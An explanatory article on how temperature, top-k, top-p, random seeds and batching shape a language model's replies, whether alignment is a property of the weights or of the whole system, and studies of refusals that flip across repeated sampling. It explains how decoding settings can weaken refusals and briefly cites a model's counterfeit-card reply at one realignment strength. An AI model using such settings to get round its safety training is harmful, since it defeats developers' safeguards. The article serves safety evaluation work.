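# Decoding settings, inference nondeterminism and what counts as a language model's disposition

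## How a language model's weights become a reply

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, continues text. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every piece of text that could come next. A separate procedure picks one piece and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The model computes the scores using numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until the model's developer trains it further.

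Part of that training is meant to make the model help with most requests and refuse some, such as those for help with a weapon. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. AI safety researchers call a model aligned when it behaves as its developers intend, and refusals are among the easier parts of that behaviour to count.

A language model's reply depends on its weights, on a decoding procedure that turns the model's scores into words, and on servers that handle many people's requests at once. The developer does not always control the decoding procedure or the servers, and in some cases nobody chooses how they affect a particular reply. People often leave out these factors when they speak of alignment as a property of the model itself, like its size.

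### From the prompt to the scores

A request starts when a user types a prompt, but the model usually receives more than that. The operator, the business that offers the chatbot or application to the public, may put its own instructions before the prompt, and its software may add earlier messages or documents from a search. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, uses the word "context" for everything that goes into the model in a given call. If the software fetches a web page that has changed since yesterday, the same question arrives in a different context, and today's run does not repeat yesterday's.

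Software then cuts the context into tokens, the units in which the model reads and writes. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The developer fixes the list of possible tokens in advance, and the list typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries.

The model uses its weights to compute a vector, or list of numbers, that represents the whole context so far. The weights also contain one vector for each token in the vocabulary. For each token, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and adds a small constant specific to that token. The result is the token's logit, its raw score. Tokens whose vectors are closely aligned with the context vector get high logits.

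Hydari and Iqbal give a small example. A customer-support system has received the words "refund order please", and the model has only four possible tokens, each standing for an action: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The context vector is (1.0, 0.5). The vector for looking up the order is (2.0, 1.0) and its constant is zero, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same calculation gives 1.35 for escalating, 1.0 for asking and −1.0 for denying. Real models have far longer vectors and many more tokens, but they calculate logits in the same way.

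Given the same weights, context and numerical conditions, a language model computes the same logits. Some training methods add randomness, such as dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random, but developers normally turn this randomness off once a model is in use. Hydari and Iqbal therefore consider it imprecise to call a model inherently random.

Training fixes the weights, but the developer or the company that hosts the model decides which weights a product's name refers to. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a provider may release a new version under an old name without telling anyone. A customer who notices a change in behaviour cannot always tell whether the weights or another part of the system changed.

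Logits are not yet probabilities. They can be negative and they do not add up to one. A standard formula called softmax converts them. For a list of n tokens with logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. In the support example the four exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. Their sum is 19.125, and dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities below.

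| Token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.637 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.202 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.142 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.019 |

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. Because an exponential is never zero, every token has a nonzero probability in exact arithmetic. Softmax by itself therefore never rules out any reply, whether a refusal or compliance.

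This is the formula at temperature 1. The decoding procedure divides the logits by a setting called temperature before it applies softmax, and dividing by 1 changes nothing. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), which compares language models at different temperatures, describes temperature 1 as the model's learned distribution without modification.

### From the scores to the words

The model has now produced a table of probabilities and no text. A decoding rule has to pick a token from the table.

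The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest probability. Under this rule, the model in the example looks up the order every time. Services and researchers also call this temperature 0, though the software has to treat that setting as a special case because the sampling formula divides by the temperature.

The alternative is sampling, in which the decoder draws a token at random according to the probabilities. If the four probabilities are laid end to end along a line from 0 to 1, looking up the order covers 0 to 0.637, escalating covers 0.637 to 0.839, asking covers 0.839 to 0.981, and denying covers the rest. The computer generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. It picks escalating if the number is 0.70 and denying if the number is 0.99. Denying is picked about once in fifty draws, and never under greedy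 decoding. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, remove unlikely tokens from the table before the draw.

How people access a model determines who chooses its decoding rule and settings. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes the common methods as practical rules that users select and tune by experience or by trial and error. Anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs them on their own machine can make these choices. On a commercial service, the developer sets the defaults and limits and can change them. According to its *Release Notes*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed the default temperature for new prompts in its testing console from 0 to 1 in February 2025. In May of that year, it lowered the default top-p on its programming interface from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models to improve answers and reduce tool-use errors. The new default slightly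 changed the decoding procedure for operators who had never set top-p, without requiring any change to the weights.

Anthropic has since stopped letting customers adjust how the service picks each token on some models. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5, the service rejects any request with a temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default, as it already did on Opus 4.7. Customers can still set how much effort the model puts into a task and, within limits, whether it writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they may still have some control over how many tokens come before the answer.

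Once the decoder has picked a token, the software appends it to the context and runs the whole computation again for the next one. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the reply reaches a length limit. Each choice becomes part of the input to every later choice. If a reply begins with an apology, the model scores the next token in a context that already contains an apology. Two runs that differ at one token can therefore produce very different replies. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a list of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different twenty-token continuations.

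A refusal can come from outside this loop. According to Anthropic's guide, Opus 5 has safety classifiers for cybersecurity, which are separate programs that can cause the service to refuse a request. The customer can set the service to pass such a request automatically to an older model, Opus 4.8. A person who prompts "Opus 5" may then get an answer from a different set of weights.

### Intended and unintended variation

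The same prompt can produce different replies for two unrelated reasons. Joshi and colleagues call the first intentional randomness, which a designer adds to the decoder and can remove. They call the second implementation randomness, which comes from how machines carry out the computation and persists when sampling is off.

Sampling is the intended source of variation in a model's replies, but its results can be repeatable. Computers normally draw their random numbers from a generator, a procedure that produces a random-looking series from a starting value called the seed. The same seed gives the same series and, if everything else matches, the same reply. Hydari and Iqbal supply a short program to demonstrate this. It loads two separate copies of GPT-2, a small and old model, and gives both the same seed. On matching software and an ordinary processor, the two copies should write the same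 forty tokens, even though the program samples every one. Customers of commercial services often cannot set the seed, and a service that accepts one may promise only its best effort at repeatable replies.

Unintended variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of a sum. That order may depend on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The size of the batch depends on server load, meaning how many other people are using the service at that moment.

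The effect is usually far too small to matter. But in an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model completing a list of ingredients gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny shift reverses the order, greedy decoding picks "butter" instead, and the recipe continues from there. This happens in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a large open model gave 80 different replies when asked the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0.

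Whether this is randomness depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the full set of requests on the server, then in Thinking Machines Lab's analysis the same input always gives the same output. To a single user, the output can still look random, because it also depends on other people's requests, which the user can't control. Joshi and colleagues take the user's view, using "same input" to mean the same prompt, whatever else the server is doing.

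A new seed changes which reply is sampled without changing the probabilities of the possible replies, whereas a new temperature changes those probabilities. Numerical variation slightly changes the logits. Under sampling, this shifts the probabilities very slightly. Under greedy decoding, it either has no effect or, when two words are nearly tied, replaces one with the other.

Hydari and Iqbal write P for the probabilities that the weights give in a context, D for the decoder with its settings, and Y for the reply. Y is a draw from the distribution D(P) until someone fixes the state of the random generator, R. Fixing R, along with the weights, context, settings and numerical conditions, makes Y a definite result, D(P, R). A single reply is weak evidence about D(P), and weaker still about what the same weights would produce with another D.

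### What is it that is aligned?

Calling a model aligned is a claim about how it would reply if asked, as well as about the replies it has already given. Philosophers call a property of this kind a disposition. On the simplest account, an object is disposed to do something under certain conditions if and only if it would do it under those conditions. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a glass that is disposed to shatter when struck. The glass has this disposition even if nobody ever strikes it.

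On that simple account, a glass either has the disposition or lacks it. But with sampling, a model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth, so propensity is a more useful notion. A propensity is a disposition that comes in degrees, namely the probability of an outcome under given conditions. A fair die, for example, has a propensity of one in three to land on a number divisible by three.

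Even with the die, it is not obvious what has the propensity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, Charles Sanders Peirce attributed it in 1910 to the die itself, as a kind of habit. In the 1950s, Karl Popper attributed it to the whole arrangement for throwing the die.

The same difficulty has practical consequences for language models. Suppose a model should refuse a request, and compliance is the least likely continuation, with a probability of about one in fifty, as "deny the request" was in the support example. Under greedy decoding, the model refuses every time it is tested. With sampling at temperature 1, a service that receives the request a thousand times will comply about twenty times. The weights are the same in both cases, so it is unclear what should be called aligned.

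One could attribute a disposition such as alignment to any of three things. The first is the weights, the file of numbers that stays the same however anyone runs it. The second is the configured system, which combines the weights with particular decoding settings and a serving stack (the hardware, number format, software and batching rules that run the model for users). The third is the outputs, the replies that people receive.

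## How temperature, top-k and top-p change the chance of a refusal

The same decoding setting can make refusals more common for one prompt and less common for another, depending on how much probability the model's weights assign to refusing and to complying.

### Temperature

With the temperature written as T, the softmax formula becomes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, credit the method to a 1985 paper by Ackley and colleagues. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the denominator and leaves the odds between the two:

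pᵢ / pⱼ = exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T) = (exp(zᵢ − zⱼ))^(1/T)

The expression inside the outer brackets is the odds at temperature 1. The odds between any two tokens at temperature T are therefore their odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T.

Suppose a model answers a harmful request with one of two opening tokens. At T = 1, "Sorry", which begins a refusal, has a probability of 99%, and "Sure", which begins a compliant answer, has 1%, so the odds of compliance are 1 to 99. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to 1 to 9,801, a probability of about 0.01%. Raising it to 2 takes their square root, which gives 1 to 9.95, or 9.1%. Compliance is roughly 900 times as likely at T = 2 as at T = 0.5.

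This example might suggest that a low temperature is the safe choice, but it only works because the refusal was the likeliest token. Suppose instead that the model has three ways to begin a refusal, at 20% each, and one way to begin a compliant answer, at 40%. At temperature 1 it refuses 60% of the time. The odds between the compliant opening and any single refusal opening are 2 to 1, so at temperature T the chance of compliance is

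2^(1/T) / (2^(1/T) + 3)

| Setting | Compliance, first example (1% against 99%) | Compliance, second example (40% against three at 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 9.1% | 32% |
| T = 1 | 1% | 40% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.01% | 57% |
| Greedy decoding | never | always |

In the second example, the probability of refusing is split among three tokens. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the most likely token, which here is the compliant one. Below a temperature of about 0.63, the model complies more often than it refuses. Under greedy decoding it always complies, although the three refusal tokens together have most of the probability.

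Greedy decoding can also make a model look safer than it is, because it picks only the most likely token at each step. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) reports that models that seemed aligned under greedy decoding still produced toxic content when sampled.

Both examples leave out the rest of the vocabulary, which is reasonable at low temperatures but badly wrong at high ones. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one refusal opening might have a 98% probability and one compliant opening 1%, with the other 99,998 tokens sharing the last 1% equally. At T = 2, each of those other tokens is still very unlikely, but together they hold about 97% of the probability. The refusal opening drops to 3% and the compliant opening to 0.3%. The odds between the two have shifted towards compliance, as the formula requires,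 but the model now mostly produces nonsense. Real models do not spread the remainder so evenly, but the example shows why raising the temperature can reduce refusals without producing usable harmful answers.

### Top-k and top-p

Holtzman and colleagues call these leftover tokens the "unreliable tail" of the distribution. When they had GPT-2 Large continue a passage about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns, sampling from all the tokens produced incoherent text. Beam search, which keeps several partial continuations at once and looks for a highly probable one, kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Top-k and top-p sampling are meant to avoid both failures by cutting off the tail and sampling from the rest.

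Top-k keeps the k tokens with the highest probabilities. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods then rescale the survivors so that they add up to one. If S is the total probability of the tokens kept, the new probabilities are

p′ᵢ = pᵢ / S if token i is kept, and p′ᵢ = 0 otherwise.

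In the second refusal example, the compliant opening has a probability of 40%. With top-p = 0.5, this is below the threshold, so the decoder also keeps one of the three refusal openings, which brings the total to 60%. The chance of compliance becomes 0.40/0.60, or two thirds. The three refusals are equally likely, so the software has to choose which one to keep. Top-k gives the same result with k = 2, and a chance of one half with k = 3. At top-p = 0.4, the decoder keeps only the compliant opening. As with low temperature, refusal becomes less likely because its probability is spread over several tokens.

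Neither rule depends on what a token means. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson and Koller, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why such cuts improve text. It proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability, meaning that it could occur in the kind of text the model learned to imitate. The guarantee concerns only whether language is plausible, so it doesn't rule out instructions for making a weapon.

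The difference between a very small probability and zero matters when a service handles many requests. No temperature above zero can rule a token out, because softmax never produces a probability of zero. In the first refusal example, the compliant opening has a chance of about one in 9,800 at T = 0.5, so there is a 64% chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 independent requests. With top-p = 0.95, the refusal opening is the only one kept, and the compliant opening has a probability of exactly zero.

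A small change in top-p can determine whether a compliant opening remains possible. Anthropic, for example, lowered its default from 0.999 to 0.99. Suppose one refusal opening has a probability of 99.5% and a compliant opening has the other 0.5%. If a service follows the definition above, a top-p of 0.999 keeps the compliant opening, while 0.99 removes it.

Top-k, by contrast, would keep the compliant opening for the same prompt at any k of 2 or more, because it keeps a fixed number of tokens regardless of their probability. Holtzman and colleagues criticise top-k for this reason. When one token has nearly all the probability, a large k keeps unsuitable tokens and rescaling raises their chances, while a small k removes good tokens when many are reasonable.

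Temperature can also change which tokens top-p keeps if the decoder applies temperature first, as is common. In the first example with top-p = 0.95, compliance is impossible at T = 1. Raising the temperature shrinks the refusal's share, which falls below 95% at a temperature of about 1.56. Top-p then keeps the compliant opening too, and its chance jumps from zero to about 5%. At T = 2 it is 9.1%, the same as without top-p. A test at T = 1.5 would therefore find no compliance, even though the rate at T = 1.6 is about 5%. Top-k causes no such jump, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

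Even when a decoding setting gives a token a probability of exactly zero, it does so only for that step. The decoder chooses a new set of permitted tokens at each step, so a setting that rules out a compliant opening can still allow a reply that starts with a refusal and then complies. In one sample reply, described below, the model says that it does not condone crime and then gives a general overview of how to make a counterfeit credit card.

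### Tempering tokens and tempering whole replies

Tempering a distribution means raising its probabilities to a power and rescaling them. Temperature does this one token at a time. The result is not the same as tempering the probabilities of complete replies, so a low temperature does not necessarily favour the model's most likely replies overall. Karan and Du (2025) prove this in *Reasoning with Sampling* and call the belief that the two are equivalent a common misconception.

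The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, so greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, can miss the most likely reply. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of starting with opening A and a 40% chance of starting with opening B. A leads to a refusal that the model can phrase in ten equally likely ways, so each version has a probability of 6%. B leads to a single compliant reply, which has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a refusal, although the compliant reply is more likely than any one version of the refusal.

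Lowering the temperature produces the same conflict in a milder form. At T = 0.5, the decoder squares the two opening probabilities, giving 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69% for A and 31% for B. The ten versions of the refusal remain equally likely at the second step. Squaring the probabilities of whole replies instead gives each refusal 0.06² = 0.0036, or 0.036 for all ten. The compliant reply gets 0.40² = 0.16, which is 82% of the total.

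| Procedure | Refusal (opening A) | Compliance (opening B) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Squaring each token's probability (T = 0.5) | 69% | 31% |
| Squaring each whole reply's probability | 18% | 82% |
| Greedy decoding | always | never |
| Choosing the likeliest whole reply | never | always |

The two methods differ in when they rescale. *Power-SMC* (2026) explains that temperature makes the probabilities add up to one at every token, whereas whole-reply tempering does so only once, over all complete replies. If p(y) is the probability of reply y at temperature 1, whole-reply tempering with power α gives

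p(y)^α / Z

where Z is the total of p(y)^α over every possible reply. Temperature sampling with T = 1/α has the same numerator but a different denominator, the product of the rescaling factors at each step. Those factors depend on the path the reply takes. In the example, the first factor is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 for either opening. After A the second factor is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and after B it is 1. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies the refusals' share by ten and cancels the penalty for being spread over ten phrasings.

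Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give an exact formula for the difference. For two candidate tokens a and b, the odds under whole-reply tempering equal the odds under temperature multiplied by

exp((1 − α)(H(a) − H(b)))

Here H is the Rényi entropy of order α, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over the continuations of a token. If there are n equally likely continuations, H is log n. In the example, α is 2, H(A) is log 10 and H(B) is zero, so the multiplier is one tenth. The odds of A against B are 2.25 under temperature and 0.225 under whole-reply tempering. If the model had one stock refusal and ten ways to comply, the multiplier would raise the odds of a refusal instead.

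Commercial temperature settings use the token-level method because it takes little computation. Applying temperature exactly to whole replies would require adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. Karan and Du approximate this with a procedure that repeatedly rewrites part of a draft and accepts or rejects the new version by comparing whole-reply probabilities. According to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), their procedure takes about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on a set of mathematics problems. Karan and Du report that it brought untuned models close to the scores of models trained by reinforcement learning on several reasoning tasks, and above them on some.

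However, a highly probable reply need not be a good one. When Holtzman and colleagues widened their beam search to 64 or more partial continuations, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately without writing anything. Each added token multiplies a reply's probability by a number below one, which favours short replies. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, observed a similar effect when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to produce replies that had a high probability before training. By the end, its accuracy on a standard mathematics test was 19.6%. When they left the end-of-reply token out of the calculation, which removed the reward for stopping early, accuracy was 60.0%. If refusals are shorter than the answers they replace, whole-reply tempering could favour them simply because they are short. The mathematics experiments did not test this.

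### What training does to the odds

The examples so far took the probabilities of refusing and complying as given. Developers shape these probabilities partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a reward function scores each one, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. For a harmful request, the reward function might score a refusal higher than a compliant answer.

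Pushing only for reward causes trouble. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best solution would then put all the probability on the single highest-scoring reply, or share it among replies tied for first place. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the same model before this stage of training. For a given prompt, training then tries to maximise

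(average of r(y)) − β × (average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))

where y is a reply, r(y) its reward, π(y) its probability under the model in training and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model. Both averages are over replies drawn from π. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, so researchers call the method KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

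At the maximum, no small transfer of probability from one reply to another can improve the total. This requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to have the same value for every reply. Solving for π(y) gives the optimum, which *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives for rewards based on human preferences and for rewards based on checking whether an answer is correct:

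π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Training multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows with the reply's reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. A smaller β increases the reward's effect. Some papers call β a temperature, but it is a training setting, separate from the decoder's T.

Tempering whole replies from this optimum with power 1/T gives probabilities proportional to

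π_ref(y)^(1/T) × exp(r(y)/(βT))

Training with a penalty of βT instead of β would have produced the same second factor. At T = 0.5, the reward counts double, as if the developer had halved β. But tempering also raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1/T, which retraining with a new β would not do. Lowering the temperature therefore strengthens the effects of both the safety training and whatever preferences the model had before it.

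A case with two possible replies shows the difference. Suppose the reference model complied with a request 90% of the time and training reduced this to 1%. The odds of refusal rose from 1:9 to 99:1, so the reward multiplied them by 891. The table compares tempering the trained model with retraining it from the reference under a different penalty. Each reply is a single token, so tempering whole replies and tempering individual tokens give the same result.

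| Change | Compliance after tempering | Compliance after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5, or half the penalty | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| No change | 1% | 1% |
| T = 2, or double the penalty | 9.1% | 23% |
| T or penalty without limit | 50% | 90% |

High temperature weakens the effect of alignment training by bringing the probabilities of the replies closer together. Unlike raising the penalty, it does not return the model to its earlier behaviour, in which it complied nine times out of ten.

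Mittal and colleagues study a general formula in which the power on the reference model and the weight on the reward can vary separately. Ordinary KL-regularised training keeps the power at 1, and whole-reply tempering changes both together. In their mathematics experiments, increasing the reward's weight improved accuracy and made training more stable, while raising the power to sharpen the reference model's distribution gave limited and unreliable gains.

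Tomihari and Sato prove that whole-reply tempering gives the same distribution as further KL-regularised training in which the reward for a reply is the logarithm of the probability it already has. The power α equals 1 + 1/β. This reward does not measure harm. They also show that the gain in any other reward, such as a safety score, depends on its covariance with the log-probability of replies, so sharpening makes a model safer on a given prompt if its more likely replies tend to be safer. In the example with ten refusals and one compliant reply, the more likely replies were not the safer ones.

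### Settings that training did not sample

The optimum assigns a probability to every reply, so in theory it also determines behaviour at every temperature. Trained weights only approximate the optimum, and they are fitted using replies that the model generated during training with particular decoder settings.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that when the training software samples at a temperature other than 1, the replies come from a different distribution from the one it is trying to improve. According to *Let it Calm* (2025), temperatures far from 1 can make this mismatch severe, which makes the estimates that guide training very noisy. Developers still use other temperatures when they work better. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that training on reasoning tasks was more stable with sampling at 1.2 than at 0.6, and that the lower temperature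 reduced both the reward and the test scores. A model's training temperature may therefore differ from the temperature its users choose.

Suppose a compliant opening has a chance of one in 100,000 under the training settings and a single refusal opening has the remaining probability. In 100,000 sampled replies to that prompt, the reward function would score the compliant opening about once on average, so it would have almost no influence on what the model writes after that opening. If a user then samples at T = 2, the compliant opening appears about once in 317 replies, and the text that follows may refuse, comply or make little sense. Behaviour at settings that training did not sample is therefore an extrapolation, and the reward earned during training is weak evidence that it will be good.

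This risk is smaller at lower temperatures, because the model mostly produces openings that were common in training. But lowering the temperature still changes how often each opening occurs, as the example with three refusals showed, and the training reward was averaged over the original frequencies.

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) treat the problem as a mismatch between training and use. They describe any decoding procedure as a function that turns the model's distribution over replies into another, and prove that for a known procedure there is an altered reward that makes standard training optimal for it. They tested two cases, one in which the system generates several replies and returns the best, and one in which an attacker asks repeatedly and keeps the worst. Training for the procedure in advance improved results by up to 3–8%, measured by how often a judge preferred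 the trained model's output to the original's. They did not test temperature. The method also requires the developer to know how people will run the model, but someone who downloads the weights can choose a procedure the developer never considered.

### Adjusting alignment while decoding

If a decoder can imitate a different training penalty, the strength of alignment becomes another setting. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, introduced a way to do this without retraining. The optimum above implies that exp(r(y)/β) is proportional to π*(y)/π_ref(y), so anyone with both models can recover the effect of the reward without having the reward function. Training with a penalty of β/λ would have produced probabilities proportional to

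π_ref(y) × (π*(y)/π_ref(y))^λ

Calculating this for whole replies is impractical, so Liu and colleagues approximate it token by token. At each step they run both models, add λ times the aligned model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's logits, and apply softmax. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, and setting it to 1 gives the aligned model. Values above 1 approximate the effect of a weaker penalty than the developer used, and therefore stronger alignment.

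Ordinary temperature is a special case of this formula. If the reference model gave every token the same logit, its contribution would cancel in the softmax and leave the aligned logits multiplied by λ, which is the same as sampling at temperature 1/λ. Temperature therefore adjusts the aligned model relative to a uniform distribution, while decoding-time realignment adjusts it relative to the reference model it started from.

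Liu and colleagues illustrated the method by asking Zephyr-7b, an open chat model, how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0, the reply gave steps. At λ = 1/6, it disavowed crime and then offered the overview mentioned earlier. At λ = 1, it advised against the idea and warned of legal consequences. At λ = 10, it still warned the user, but the words began to run together. These few replies to one prompt show the kind of change the method can produce, but they don't measure a refusal rate.

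Their broader tests support the approximation. On a summarisation task, they compared realigned models with models retrained from scratch at six penalty strengths, using 1,000 test items and another language model as the judge. The two sets performed similarly, even for values of λ above 1, and some of the weaker penalties gave better summaries than the original. In a separate task, where a model had to rewrite arguments without inventing new ones, λ = 5 made it copy them word for word and lose coherence. Decoding with two models also takes twice the time and memory.

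Later work has tried to remove the need to run two models. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to reproduce the mixed distribution, which fixes the chosen λ in its weights. For users who want to keep λ adjustable, they also added a small trainable layer that lets one model produce both sets of logits. They compare this adjustable λ to a temperature setting.

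They also tested Liu and colleagues' original method at λ = 2 on a benchmark in which a judge compares chat replies with those of a fixed rival. It raised the win rate of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 20% with ordinary alignment training to 29%. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate fell from 11% to 4.5%, although its score on a second chat benchmark rose. The results table gives the same figures on the first benchmark for another small model, so one of the entries may be a copying error. Neither benchmark measures refusals, but the uneven results are a reason to test a value of λ on each model before relying on it.

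Korbak and colleagues had already described fine-tuning and decoding-time methods as two ways of approximating the same target distribution. Fine-tuning stores the change in the weights, while decoding-time methods apply it each time the model runs. If one model refuses because its developer trained it at a certain penalty strength, and another refuses because its decoder imitates that strength, the two could give almost the same replies despite having different weights.

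## What tests find when temperature and random seed are varied

Safety testers often send each harmful request to a model once and record whether it refuses. The result is one sample from the model's distribution of replies, at whatever temperature the testers used. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, repeated the test twenty times per request to see how often the outcome changed.

### Twenty replies to each request

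The 876 requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections that researchers use to test refusals. Larsen used the plain requests, without the extra text that attackers add to trick a model. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights answered them: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every request at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five seeds at each temperature, for 70,080 replies in all. Larsen turned off top-k and top-p, so above temperature 0 the decoder could pick any token in the vocabulary.

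Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer with caveats, or compliance. A prompt flips when two of its replies get different labels. Over all twenty replies, between 18% and 28% of prompts flipped at least once, depending on the model. These figures mix the effects of temperature and seed. The table gives the share of prompts that flipped among the five replies at a single temperature, where only the seed changes.

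| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All twenty replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Mean | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% |

Llama's flip rate rose most steeply, more than quadrupling between temperatures 0 and 1, while Qwen 3's barely changed above 0.3. The flips at temperature 0 are surprising because greedy decoding doesn't use the seed. Some come from numerical differences in the computation and others from the judge.

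A flip rate also depends on how many replies the tester draws. If a model complies with a prompt 1% of the time and otherwise refuses, a tester who draws five replies has about a 5% chance of seeing a flip, and one who draws twenty has about an 18% chance. With more seeds, Larsen would probably have counted more flips in the same models.

Larsen's other measure, the Safety Stability Index, is the share of replies to a prompt that have the most common label. Calculated separately for each temperature, its mean fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. The fall is statistically significant, but with so many prompts and models, even a small effect would be. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the prompts rank the four temperatures, was only 0.038. On average across the models, all twenty replies had the same label for about three quarters of prompts.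 Temperature therefore had a large effect on a minority of prompts and no effect measurable with these labels on the rest.

### What the flips consist of

Some flips came from the judge, whose labels were themselves sampled because Larsen had left it at its default temperature of 1. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 of the prompts, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of these sets. Those nine are a ninth of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at that temperature. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to only one of 643 sets of identical replies. Comparing labels on identical replies can't detect judge errors on replies that differ even slightly.

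A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the replies of two of the models and agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. In most of the disagreements, Llama labelled a reply as a refusal and Claude labelled it as partial or full compliance. This happened with 2,520 replies, and the reverse happened with 203. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The difference does not measure judge error, because the judges tend to disagree on borderline replies, and a model produces more of those when it sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies.

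Many flips were between a refusal and a partial answer. Tests often use only two labels, safe and unsafe. When Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%. The 11.4% figure is the most relevant to safety because it is the share of prompts for which a model fully complied in some replies but not in others.

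Copyright requests also had a large effect on the results. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 that asked for copyrighted text. Their mean stability was 0.568, and 89% scored below 0.8, Larsen's threshold for calling a prompt unstable. Only 22% of the 118 hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts scored below that threshold. The models complied with copyright requests 45.9% of the time. Larsen suggests that safety training gives models clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing protected text is harmful.

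Copyright prompts don't account for all the flips, however. Even if every copyright prompt had flipped in every model, about 14% of the other prompts would still have flipped on average. A set of requests without copyright material would probably have a lower flip rate than Larsen's, but not zero.

Larsen also measured how often a few replies give the same verdict as the full set. For each prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, the reference verdict was the most common label among the five replies at that temperature. Llama 3.1 70B judged the replies this time.

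| Replies drawn | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

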